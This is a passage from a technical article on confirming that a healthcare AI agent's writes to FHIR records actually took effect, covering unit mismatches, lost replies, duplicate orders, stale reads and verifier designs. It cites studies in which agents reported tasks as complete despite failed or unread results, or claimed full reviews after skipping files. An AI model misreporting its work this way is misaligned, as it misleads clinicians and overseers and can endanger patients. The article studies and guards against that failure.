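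Units have both a display text and a code, ideally from the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM). With UCUM codes, a program can convert two quantities to a common unit before comparing them. This conversion can be wrong for electrolytes because UCUM treats one equivalent as one mole. That is correct for potassium, whose ion has a single charge. But a calcium ion has two charges, so 1 mmol of calcium is 2 mEq, and a verifier using the standard conversion would accept an order for half or double the intended dose. The verifier needs a specific rule for drugs whose ions have more than one charge.

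A glucose meter that cannot read above 600 mg/dL reports ">600", and FHIR stores the ">" in a separate comparator field. If that field is lost, the record shows exactly 600 mg/dL, which nobody measured. HL7 specifies that programs must never ignore the comparator.

### The three verdicts

The verdict is "confirmed" only if every clause of the postcondition is true. It is "not confirmed" if the verifier has read the current record and at least one clause is false. In all other cases it is "unknown", for example when the read failed, the login lacks access to a field, the program has no mapping between two drug codes, or a recent write is not visible yet (the next section covers these stale reads).

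Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use the same three outcomes, which they call true, false and unknown. Their verifiers only read the record, so repeating a check cannot change it.

After a confirmed verdict, the agent can tell the nurse that the order is in. After a verdict of not confirmed, the next step depends on whether the entry is missing or wrong. A missing order may need sending again, under conditions that the next section covers. If the order is there but has the wrong dose, the agent should correct or cancel it, because sending it again would leave the patient with two orders. After an unknown verdict, the agent should say that it doesn't know, and involve a person if another read doesn't settle the matter. False alarms can cause harm because the agent may "repair" a correct order into a wrong one.

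The log should contain the postcondition, the request, the reply's code and headers, the entry that the verifier read, the result for each field and the verdict. It should also contain the entry's version, because someone may change the order later. FHIR's audit entries point to a specific version for the same reason. If the server hid some fields from the reader, HL7 advises that the audit record will probably need to list them.

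### The potassium order, step by step

A clinician has told the agent to give Patient/4471 a single oral dose of 40 mEq of potassium chloride. The postcondition is the one given above. The read before the write finds no active potassium orders. The agent then sends this request, shortened here to leave out the addresses that identify each code system (the drug codes are invented):

```
POST MedicationRequest

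{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/4471"},
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [{"code": "KCL-ORAL"}]
  },
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "timing": {"repeat": {"count": 1}},
    "route": {"coding": [{"code": "PO"}]},
    "doseAndRate": [{
      "doseQuantity": {"value": 40, "unit": "mEq", "code": "meq"}
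    }]
  }]
}
```

The server replies with 201, the location MedicationRequest/9032/_history/1 and the ETag W/"1". The verifier sends GET MedicationRequest/9032 and receives the stored order:

```
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "id": "9032",
  "meta": {
    "versionId": "1",
    "lastUpdated": "2026-12-07T14:02:11Z"
  },
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/4471"},
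  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [{"code": "NAT-20817"}, {"code": "KCL-ORAL"}],
    "text": "Potassium chloride, oral"
  },
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "timing": {"repeat": {"count": 1}},
    "route": {"coding": [{"code": "PO"}]},
    "doseAndRate": [{
      "doseQuantity": {"value": 40, "unit": "mg", "code": "mg"}
    }]
  }]
}
```

It also searches for the patient's active medication orders and finds 9032 as the only one for potassium. The comparison looks like this:

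| Field | Expected | Stored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Patient/4471 | Patient/4471 | Match |
| Drug | KCL-ORAL | NAT-20817, KCL-ORAL | Match, with a code added |
| Dose | 40 | 40 | Match |
| Unit | meq | mg | **Mismatch** |
| Route | PO (by mouth) | PO | Match |
| Timing | One dose | One dose | Match |
| Status | active | active | Match |
| Intent | order | order | Match |
| doNotPerform, reported | Absent or false | Absent | Match |
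| New potassium orders | 1 | 1 | Match |
| Identifier, version, update time | Set by the server | 9032, 1, 14:02:11 | Expected addition |

The verdict is "not confirmed" because the program can establish that 40 mg of potassium chloride is not 40 mEq. All the other rows match, but the postcondition requires every clause to be true.

The agent should not tell the nurse that the order is in. It could try to correct the unit, but the server probably applied its own rule and may do so again. Since the order is active and the pharmacy may already be preparing it, it is safer to alert a clinician or pharmacist immediately and give them both values. If the server had stored 40 mmol, the verdict would have been confirmed.

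The repeat blood test needs its own postcondition and its own read. The agent can report the whole task as done only if both orders are confirmed.

### Updates

When the agent changes an existing order, the verifier has to check that the intended field changed and that the others did not. For example, if the agent uses a PUT to lower the dose to 20 mEq but leaves out the route, it may delete the route. The verifier therefore compares the follow-up read with a read from before the write. The postcondition is that the dose is 20 mEq and every other clinical field is unchanged.

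That first read also helps prevent the agent from overwriting someone else's work. The agent sends the version from that read back with the update, in an If-Match header. If anyone has changed the order in the meantime, the version no longer matches and the server refuses the update with the code 412. This protection is usually optional, but the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API* makes it compulsory for its central services. Those services return 412 for a missing header and 409 for a version that doesn't match, so a verifier cannot assume the codes mean the same thing on every server.

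For a PUT, HL7 allows a 201 only if the server created a new entry. If an agent tries to change an order and gets a 201, it has probably used the wrong identifier, and the original order is still in force.

A successful update can also leave the old value in place. HL7 gives the example of a patient registry that accepts a new date of birth only from administrative systems and ignores one from a clinical system. Less commonly, a server may keep any field that an update leaves out, so an agent can't clear a field by omitting it. When an agent tries to clear a field, the postcondition has to include the field's absence.

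### Corrections and removals

Under HL7's rules, a server should return a success code for a delete request even if the entry does not exist. Suppose the agent wants to remove order 9032 but sends a DELETE for 9023, which is not in use. The server returns a success code and a follow-up read of 9023 finds nothing, so the deletion appears confirmed even though order 9032 is still active. The verifier therefore has to take the identifier from the read before the write and search the patient's active orders again afterwards.

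Reading a deleted entry normally returns the code 410, while reading one that never existed returns 404. Servers that don't track deletions return 404 for both.

Deleting an order is often the wrong step, because it removes the record without implying anything about the drug itself. Changing its status to "cancelled", "stopped" or "entered-in-error" is better. HL7 defines "entered-in-error" to mean that nobody should treat the entry as valid. The follow-up read should then show that order 9032 still exists with its new status and no longer appears among the active orders.

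To replace a wrong order, the agent makes two writes, one to cancel the old order and one to create the new one. The verifier should check that exactly one of the two orders is active. FHIR's priorPrescription field links the new order to the one it replaces, and checking this link helps anyone who later wonders why there are two orders.

### Free-text notes

A note's patient, author, type and status need an exact comparison, as an order's fields do. The note's text needs a different check because it has no fields to compare.

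FHIR can store a note as an attachment, with its size in bytes and a hash, which is a short value calculated from the content. HL7 included the hash so that programs can tell whether the content has changed. The verifier can calculate the hash of the text that the agent sent and compare it with the hash of the text it reads back. If they match, the server has stored the note unchanged. If they differ, the cause may be trivial, because even an extra space changes the hash and many systems alter line breaks or add a heading. The verifier should then compare the words, ignoring spacing and known headings, which will still detect a note that has lost its last paragraph.

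Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a language model can judge the postcondition when the stored content is unstructured. Liu and colleagues do something similar in their tests, where a program checks the orders and a model scores the written documents as pass, partial or fail against a list of criteria. But those scores measure the quality of the agent's writing. A follow-up read only has to establish whether the record holds the note the agent sent, which an ordinary text comparison can usually do.

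### Agents that work through screens

An agent that types into the EHR's screens gets no identifier, version or returned copy. The order form may still show "40 mEq" because the agent just typed it there, even if nothing was saved. To do a real follow-up read, the agent has to leave the form, reopen the patient's chart, check the name and date of birth, and find the order in the list. The agent should also look at this list before it starts, so that it can tell the new order from older ones.

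Reading from the screen introduces errors of its own. A list may shorten the dosing instructions or hide some orders below the visible area, and a model can misread a small "4.0" as "40".

A hospital can avoid most of this by having the agent write through the screens while the verifier reads through the API. This will often be possible because read access is more common than write access. Since the verifier has no identifier to look up, it can search the patient's orders before and after the write and compare the lists. Developers of tests for screen-based agents also check the record directly. In *MedUIGym* (2026), the evaluator looks for the requested orders, notes or other changes in the patient's record.

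Some tasks extend beyond the EHR. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes HealthAdminBench, which tests agents on insurance approvals and equipment orders that involve an EHR, insurers' websites and a fax system. A read of the EHR checks only what the agent wrote there. To check a request on an insurer's website, the agent would have to look it up on that site.

NYU Langone's bot could reopen the chart after each update and compare the follow-up date with the one in its spreadsheet. If the hospital's API exposes that date, a separate program could fetch it for the comparison instead.

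## What if the reply is lost or the follow-up read is out of date?

Suppose the agent sends the order for 40 mEq of potassium chloride and no reply arrives. After 30 seconds, the program around the model stops waiting and gives the model a timeout error. The request may never have reached the server, in which case there is no order. The server may have stored the order just before the connection dropped. Or it may still be working on the request and will store the order in another ten seconds. The agent gets the same error in all three cases, which makes this an ambiguous write.

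If the agent resends the order, the patient may end up with two orders and 80 mEq of potassium. If it gives up, the patient may get none.

### How many orders go wrong

Consider 1,000 orders where 2% of the replies never arrive, half of them because the connection failed after the server had stored the order. These rates are assumptions for the sake of arithmetic, not measurements. The agent then has 20 orders without a reply, of which 10 are in the record and 10 are not. If every resent order goes through, the results are as follows:

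| What the agent does when no reply arrives | Duplicate orders | Missing orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the order again | 10 | 0 |
| Gives up | 0 | 10 |
| Checks the record first, with a perfect check | 0 | 0 |
| Checks first, but the check misses 10% of stored orders | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the check finds nine of the ten stored orders. The agent resends the one it missed, which creates a duplicate, and the ten that the server never stored. The expected number of duplicates is

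*N* × *p* × *s* × *m* = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1,

where *N* is the number of orders, *p* the share of lost replies, *s* the share of those orders that the server stored, and *m* the chance that the check misses a stored order.

Giving up is also less safe than it appears in the table. The agent would report all 20 orders as failed even though 10 are in the record. If a nurse then entered those 10 again, they would be duplicated.

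A 10% miss rate would create many more duplicates if the agent checked all 1,000 orders and resent every one it couldn't find. The 980 orders with a normal reply would produce 98 duplicates, almost ten times as many as blind retries after timeouts. Checking after every write is still worthwhile, but if the server has returned a 201, the agent shouldn't resend an order just because a read didn't find it. It should read the address given in the reply and ask a person if the order isn't there.

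### Checking before a retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call their method verify-before-retry. Adapted to the potassium order, it works like this:

1. Read the patient's current orders, create a unique key for the new order, and save both.
2. Send the order with the key.
3. If the server clearly refuses the order, report the failure. If it returns a success code, make the usual follow-up read.
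4. If the reply is missing or unclear, wait briefly and look for the order in the record.
5. If the order is there and meets the postcondition, stop, because the write is confirmed.
6. If the read fails or may be out of date, wait longer and read again.
7. If a reliable read shows that the order is missing, send it again with the same key.
8. Check the record again. If the answer is still unclear at a fixed deadline, report "unknown" and involve a person.

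The published pseudocode instead returns "failure" when its rounds run out, even if every check was inconclusive. It also returns "failure" if it resends the action in the last round, because it never reads the reply to that attempt. The tests described below allowed only one retry, so a literal implementation with that limit would report every resent order as failed. The software in the tests may have handled this better, but anyone who copies the pseudocode should add the final check.

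### Making a repeated order harmless

Checking before resending can still result in a duplicate order. The agent may look for the order, find nothing and send it again before the server finishes processing the slow original request. The agent cannot prevent this by reading, so the server has to recognise the second request as a repeat.

An idempotency key lets it do that. The key is a label that the program sends with the request, and the server carries out requests with the same key at most once. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the request itself:

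*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

The hash turns these values into one short string, and the timestamp bucket is the time rounded to some interval. A program can recalculate the key at any time, but this method could go wrong with drug orders. With one-hour buckets, an order sent at 1:59 and repeated at 2:01 would have two different keys, and the server would accept both. The key would also change if the model worded the dosing text differently on its second attempt. If a doctor wanted two identical doses within the hour, the server might discard the second.

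A random key avoids these problems if the program creates it once per order and saves it. AWS (2025) recommends this for HealthLake, Amazon's cloud service for storing FHIR data, which gained idempotency keys in April 2025. Health Gorilla's *Idempotent Requests* gives similar advice for the company's health-data API. One use Health Gorilla lists is for diagnostic orders when the client cannot confirm that the order succeeded. The program around the model should create and store the key, because a model that starts the tool call over could easily make up a new one.

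Health Gorilla's keys typically work for up to an hour, so an agent that returns to an unfinished task in the afternoon could duplicate an order from the morning, even with the right key.

Conditional creation can also prevent duplicate orders on servers that have no idempotency keys. The program puts its own request number, such as req-58213, in the order's "identifier" field, which FHIR provides for labels from outside the server. This number is separate from the server's own identifier for the order, 9032. The server creates the order only if no existing order has that request number, so if the first attempt worked, the repeat changes nothing.

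Microsoft's *Supported FHIR Features* lists conditional creation, but how well this prevents duplicate orders depends on how a server implements it. If a slow original request and its retry arrive together, both may find no matching order. An older edition of Firely's *FHIR RESTful API*, the documentation for a commercial FHIR server, warned that two conditional creates could both succeed for this reason.

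Some servers also let the program choose the order's address. The program can then send a PUT to that address with the header "If-None-Match: *", which on HealthLake succeeds only if nothing exists there yet. If a retry returns the code 412, the first attempt probably worked. Because the program chose the address, it knows where to look for the order even without a reply.

### Retrying an update

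The version check in the If-Match header also makes an update safe to repeat. Suppose the agent sends a request to lower the dose in order 9032 from 40 to 20 mEq only if the order is still at version 1, and gets no reply. It can send the identical request again. If the server stored the first attempt, the order is now at version 2 and the server refuses the repeat. Otherwise the order is still at version 1 and the repeat goes through.

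A refusal does not show whose change came first, so the agent has to read the order again. If the dose is 20 mEq and the other clinical fields are unchanged, the record is as intended. If a pharmacist has meanwhile changed the route, the agent should reconsider its update or ask someone. It should not attach the new version number to its old content, because the update would pass the version check and erase the pharmacist's change.

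HealthLake refuses with the usual 412, as does the service covered in Microsoft's *REST API capabilities in the FHIR service in Azure Health Data Services*, but the current edition of Firely's *FHIR RESTful API* gives the code as 409. The code 409 has several other meanings too:

| Server | What a 409 can mean |
| --- | --- |
| AWS HealthLake | The key is a repeat, and the original entry is already in the record |
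| Health Gorilla | The key is a repeat, but the content differs, so the server rejected the request |
| Firely Server | The entry has changed since the client read it, or does not exist |
| HAPI FHIR | Two updates to the same entry collided, and this one failed |

An agent that treats every 409 as a failure would tell a nurse that a potassium order on HealthLake had failed, even though the order was in the record.

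HAPI FHIR, a widely used open-source server, can be configured to retry colliding updates automatically, according to its *JPA Server Configuration Options*. This is risky for an order that a clinician may be editing at the same moment.

These are general FHIR servers and data services, and a hospital's EHR may offer only some of these protections. Without idempotency keys or an equivalent, the check still prevents most duplicates, but a slow request can still finish after the check and create one.

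### A test with 300 runs

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested verify-before-retry in a simulated business system, in a paper dated August 2026. Their software introduced four types of failure:

- **Timeout after dispatch.** The server has started or finished the action, but the agent gets no reply.
- **Delayed visibility.** The action has worked, but a read still shows the old state.
- **Partial success.** Only some of the intended changes happen.
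- **Conflict.** The action fails because another program has changed the data since the agent last read it.

They set the probability of each failure at three levels:

| Level | Timeout | Delayed visibility | Partial success | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The tasks were the two mentioned earlier, activating a customer's account with exactly one welcome message and recording an invoice. Both agents used the same model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and could retry each operation once. The baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, while the other agent used the check and the keys. Each agent did each task 25 times at each fault level, for a total of 300 runs, and both faced the same sequence of faults.

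| Task | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, with check | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, with check | *p* for duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
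| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The paper's summary calls the reduction in duplicates significant in all settings, but by the usual threshold of 0.05 it is significant in only four of the six, and both exceptions are in the customer task. The effect is clear at the high level, where runs with duplicates fell from 18 to 5 out of 25 in the customer task and from 19 to 5 in the invoice task. For task success, only the rise from 64% to 100% is significant.

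A run could count as successful and still contain a duplicate. In the customer task at the high level, the agent with the check succeeded in all 25 runs but repeated an action in five of them. Success rates alone would therefore have missed much of the duplication, especially in the invoice task, where the baseline agent succeeded in 96% of runs and duplicated something in 76%.

The comparison probably overstates what a hospital would gain. Few developers would tell an agent to retry blindly, and timeouts are unlikely to affect a third of its requests. The 300 runs also don't show how much the check and the keys each contributed, because they were tested together.

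### When checking without retrying did as well

An additional experiment compared three versions of the agent on the customer task at the medium fault level:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Checks but does not retry | About 80% | About 20% |
| Checks, then retries if needed | About 72% | About 28% |

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues conclude that the check produces most of the benefit and that retries create new chances for duplicates and faults. They call the two versions with a check comparable, and warn against comparing these figures with those from the 300 runs because the configuration differed.

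The result may depend on how the simulated failures worked. The two percentages in each row add up to about 100, which suggests that almost every unsuccessful run failed because of a duplicate rather than a missing action. The simulated timeout occurs after the server has started or finished the action. If most actions go through despite the error, an agent that doesn't retry will leave few undone. In the example of 1,000 orders, the server never stored half of the unanswered ones, so not retrying would leave ten patients without an order unless a person took over.

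It is also odd that the version without retries produced duplicates. A likely explanation is that the software reported a failure to the model, which then called the tool again. If so, limiting automatic retries isn't enough. The program around the model also has to recognise a new tool call for the same order and give it the old key.

The study tested one small model on two tasks, with checks that the researchers wrote by hand and no real APIs or patient records. Its results support checking before a retry, but they can't show whether a clinical agent should retry at all. The researchers also acknowledge that their method fails when the verifier reads old data.

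### Why a follow-up read can show old data

A read can be stale even when the server has stored the order correctly, and there are three common causes.

A large system may keep copies of its database, called replicas, to spread the load. The main database, or primary, accepts the write, and the replicas receive it afterwards. Firely's *SQL Server Read Replica* explains that the primary can report success before the replica has the change. The delay is normally under a second but never zero. Conditional writes, including those with If-Match, use the primary, which avoids the delay.

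The public information on Microsoft's service is less clear. According to an undated answer on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, each FHIR service has a single database, so later reads immediately reflect every write. But in *Looking for replicas for search documentation*, a GitHub discussion of the server's code, a developer describes a feature that sends searches to replicas, which may lack the latest data. The developer was still working out how to release it. A hospital that uses this service should test it rather than rely on the forum answer.

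**Search indexes.** To answer searches quickly, a server keeps a separate list, called an index, of which entries contain which values. Some servers update the index only after storing the entry. Google Cloud warns of a slight delay before searches reflect a new or changed entry. HealthLake has a delay too, and by default an updated entry can disappear from search results until the index is updated. If the agent lowers a dose and immediately searches for the order, it may find neither the old version nor the new one. If it then concludes that the order is gone and creates another, the record will contain a duplicate.

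HealthLake has a "strong" consistency setting that keeps such entries in the results by including their previous version, so the verifier could still see the old dose of 40 mEq. In AWS's example, the program has to request this setting when it sends the write, and the setting doubles the write capacity used.

**Cached searches.** HAPI FHIR saves search results for one minute by default. If a client repeats a search within that time, the server returns the saved results, which omit any entries created since. A verifier that compares the patient's orders before and after a write runs the same search twice. If the second search comes within a minute of the first, the new order seems to be missing. The check then misses every stored order, and the agent creates as many duplicates as it would by retrying without checking.

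Peña (2025), in *Slot search returning outdated status values*, reported a similar problem with appointment slots. After a slot's status changed from "free" to "busy", a search still returned it as free for a while. James Agnew of the HAPI FHIR project replied that the result probably came from the cache. *General Aspects of Interacting with Services*, the documentation for a telemedicine infrastructure, also warns that repeated searches can return results up to a minute out of date.

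A client can skip HAPI FHIR's cache by adding the header "Cache-Control: no-cache" to the search. The "no-store" option is a poor substitute because it is meant for clients that want only a fixed number of results, so a verifier might miss an order further down the list.

### Reading an address instead of searching

Index delays and saved search results affect searches. A GET for MedicationRequest/9032 reads one entry at a known address, so it normally avoids both problems, although a server could still answer it from a replica. The verifier should therefore read the order by its address whenever it has one, and use a search only to look for duplicates.

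If the reply is lost, however, the agent usually doesn't have the order's address, because the address was in the reply. It has to search for the order, which is less reliable than reading it by address, to decide whether to send it again.

A request number can also help here. Google Cloud updates its index of identifiers as it stores the entry, so a search for req-58213 finds the order without delay. This works only if the search contains no other condition. If the verifier adds "status=active", for example, Google's server uses the ordinary, delayed index instead. As of July 2025, the fast index also excluded DocumentReference, the FHIR type commonly used for clinical notes, so a verifier that looks for a note after a timeout has to allow for the delay.

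### How long to keep checking

If a read might be stale, the verifier can poll the record, repeating the read at increasing intervals until a deadline. For example, it might read the record 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds after the timeout. The growing gaps avoid burdening a server that may already be overloaded.

Repeating a read helps only if the new read can return something different. If each read has a 10% chance of missing a stored order and the misses are independent, two reads both miss it 1% of the time, and the expected number of duplicates in the example falls from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 orders. But if both reads return the same cached search results, the second adds no information. The deadline therefore has to be longer than the server's known delays. On a HAPI FHIR server with default settings, a verifier that cannot skip the cache would need to wait more than a minute.

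Some servers let the client poll a write's status more directly. In March 2026, AWS added asynchronous transactions of up to 500 entries to HealthLake, with an address where the client can check the job's progress. The verifier still needs to read the orders after the job finishes.

The deadline also depends on the patient. A minute's delay rarely matters for a routine blood test due the next morning, but for an urgent drug the agent should alert someone straight away and keep checking. The next section describes an experiment with deadlines.

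### When the verdict should be "unknown"

If the verifier finds a new order with the right request number, the server must have stored it, even if the data returned is a few seconds out of date. If it finds nothing, the verdict is "unknown" unless the verifier can confirm that the data was current.

If the agent cancels order 9032 and a search still lists it as active, the search may be out of date. The agent would do no harm by sending the cancellation again, but it could do harm by telling a nurse that the order is still active.

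If the result is still unknown at the deadline, the agent should report this to a person, along with the time of the request, the request number and what each read returned. A pharmacist can then use these details to search for the order directly. The program should also save the key and keep the agent from resending the order on its own, because the original request could still go through.

### When someone else is writing too

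While the agent waits, a doctor may notice that the patient has no potassium order and enter one. The agent's next read may then return a new order for 40 mEq that matches the postcondition in every clinical field. Without a request number, the verifier would accept the doctor's order as the agent's. If the server then finished the slow original request, the patient would have two orders, and the agent would already have stopped checking.

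The request number shows whose order it is, but the agent should not resend its own order just because someone else placed the new one. The patient needs only one dose of potassium, whoever ordered it. If the agent finds any new potassium order, it should not retry automatically and should ask the doctor which order should stand.

Idempotency keys and version checks don't solve this problem. A key stops the server from carrying out the same request twice, but the doctor's order is a different request. A version check protects an existing entry, but here two people or programs create separate entries. A later section gives MedGuard's test results for delayed visibility and concurrent writers.

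### What the agent should tell people

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act as the doctor in simulated online consultations. The agents talk to a simulated patient and can create orders, referrals and follow-up plans, which stay in the system until the agent cancels or replaces them. The scoring includes whether the agent's tool calls succeed and whether they agree with the conversation. The best configuration met all the requirements in only 23.4% of consultations, and some models that made good clinical decisions did poorly on tool use.

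After a lost reply, an agent can keep its conversation consistent with the record only if it distinguishes an order it has sent from one it has found in the record. Its instructions could define three states and suitable wording for each:

| State | When it applies | What the agent could tell a nurse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | The agent has sent the order but not yet checked the record | "I've sent the potassium order and am checking that it's in the chart." |
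| Confirmed | A follow-up read meets the whole postcondition | "The order for 40 mEq of potassium is in the chart." |
| Unknown | The deadline has passed without a clear answer | "I can't tell whether the potassium order went in. Please check the chart before entering it again." |

The program around the model can set the state from the verifier's result, so that the model has only to put it into words.

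## Should the agent check its own writes?

The follow-up read on the potassium order could come from the agent that placed it, from a second model, from an ordinary program or from a person. They look at different evidence and tend to fail in different ways:

| Verifier | What it sees | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | Its own conversation, plus whatever it chooses to read | Reads the wrong thing, or reads the right thing and ignores it |
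| A second model reading the transcript | The agent's requests, the replies and the closing message | Has no view of the stored data, so it accepts bad work or rejects good work |
| A fixed program | The stored fields that its postcondition names | Misses anything the postcondition leaves out |
| A person | The chart, and often the patient | Skims the check or skips it |

### The agent

The agent is the easiest verifier to set up because it already has the tools, the login and the request. In some settings it also checks without being told to. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official test on it. This showed whether the solution was already correct when the agent began checking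 it.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. When they reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. But they detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired only about half of the errors they detected. When they reported no problem, the solution was correct 51.5% of the time.

That last figure depends on how often the first attempt is right, which in these tests was only an estimated three times in ten, based on the published rates. If a clinical agent got 95% of its orders right at the first attempt and its checks were as good as those in the tests, an order would be right about 98% of the time when the check found no error. The agent would still miss almost four in ten of its wrong orders.

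An agent that has misread the clinician's 40 mEq as 4 will expect to find 4 in the record, so it may not catch the mistake when it checks its own write. It may also overlook an error that looks plausible, such as an order for 40 mg of potassium chloride instead of 40 mEq. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents used faulty tools. The agents pointed out the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an open error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. In another test it cites, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

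Better evidence doesn't always help an agent check its own work. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents operate robots, Anthropic's Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. Yet in a follow-up analysis, a fresh model that looked at the final images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's failures.

### A second model

A fresh model has not already reasoned its way to a conclusion over many steps. But if it reads only the transcript, it has no more evidence than the agent had, and Advani's judges did only modestly better than guessing. Transcript judges also reject correct work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases where the agent had completed the task but the change did not show on the screen, such as deleting an item from a database.

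The obvious remedy is to let the second model query the data. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 516 recorded results from search, file, database and office tasks. Some judge models saw only the record of the run, while others could also use tools, including queries to a restored copy of the files or database. Judges were scored by F1, which falls when a judge accepts bad runs or rejects good ones. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3.

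The database tasks are the most similar to working in an EHR, and database access improved scores on them by only 1.8 and 6.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.2 on those tasks without access, slightly higher than either of the other models scored with it. A model that can query a database still has to choose the right query and interpret the answer. Shi and colleagues used fixed scripts, backed by a manual check, to label the database and file tasks.

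Models can also review an order before the agent sends it, as a later section describes, but that review cannot show what the server will store.

### A person

A clinician can notice problems that comparing fields would miss, such as that potassium is dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing. But it is hard to get people to check carefully every time.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI to write documents said they checked 70.3% of its output line by line. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, even though 36 of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient. The figures are these users' own estimates, and most of them used ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries.

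People also defer to suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the passage, but the least experienced left it in.

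All three studies concern judging an AI's content, which is harder than comparing a stored order with a request. But someone who compared every order would rarely find an error and would probably start to skim. It makes more sense to have people check only the orders that another verifier could not confirm.

### Five ways to decide that a task is done

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared several of these verifiers on the same runs. The study used Onedata, not health records. Onedata is a live data service that joins storage sites run by different operators, and a change made at one site takes time to reach the others.

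In the placement task, the agent had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. In the deletion task, it had to remove a file from every site. Before the agent started, the researchers set a postcondition for each task. A placement counted as complete when the file at the target site had the expected number of bytes, and a deletion counted as complete when the file's path was gone and no site still held any of its data. The deadline was 30 seconds.

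The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Gemma-4-31B and two GLM models (5.2-FP8 and 4.7-Flash). Each model did each task eight times, for 56 trials per task. The researchers ran another 56 placement trials with a 35-second delay on the transfer, so that no copy could arrive in time even though every call succeeded and the service looked healthy.

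They then applied five ways of deciding whether the task was complete:

1. **Self-report.** Accept the task if the agent says it is done.
2. **Call and health monitoring.** Accept it unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm.
3. **Transcript judge.** Ask Claude Sonnet 5 to read the agent's steps and final answer.
4. **Single read.** Read the stored state once, when the agent reports.
5. **Reads until the deadline.** Have a program read the state every three seconds and accept the task if the postcondition holds by the deadline.

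The other methods were scored against the fifth, so the fifth has no errors by definition. By the fifth method, 33 of the 56 ordinary placements succeeded and 23 failed, while 40 deletions succeeded and 16 failed.

| Method | Failed placements accepted (of 23) | Successful placements not accepted (of 33) | Delayed placements accepted (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
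| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Call and health monitoring | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Single read | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Monitoring did worst under the delay, as expected, because it checks only whether calls succeed. A hospital that relied on the server's success codes would have the same problem.

The transcript judge almost never accepted a failed trial, partly because it accepted few trials of any kind. In the deletion task it accepted none of the 56 trials, though 40 had succeeded, and it gave no verdict on 44 of the 56. A nurse who received that many false warnings would soon stop reading them.

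### Agents that read and still got it wrong

The agents falsely reported 21 placements as complete, and in 20 of those cases they had made a follow-up read first. Orzechowski and colleagues went through the logs to see what each read had returned:

| What happened | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| The read showed nothing at the target site, and the agent reported success anyway | 6 |
| The agent took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, while the target held zero bytes | 5 |
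| The file did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The agent read the total size of the parent folder and mistook it for the file | 4 |
| The agent made no follow-up read | 1 |

The five late arrivals are less serious because the file eventually arrived. In the other 15 cases with a read, the agent ignored the result or ran the wrong query. All 12 false reports of deletion also came after a read. An instruction to "always read the record after writing" would therefore have prevented very few of these errors.

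Each mistake has a close equivalent in the potassium case. An agent might see an empty order list and still report success, take a 202 code as proof that the order is in the chart, or notice that the patient has one more active order than before but not check which drug it is for.

Telling the agent exactly what to achieve helped it do the task but not judge whether it had succeeded. A separate comparison ran 56 trials with agents that were given the exact target, the postcondition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking, and 56 with agents that were not. Failures fell from 23 to 8 with this information, and transfers to the wrong target fell from 10 to none. But in six of the eight remaining failures, the agent still reported the task as complete.

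### When one read is enough

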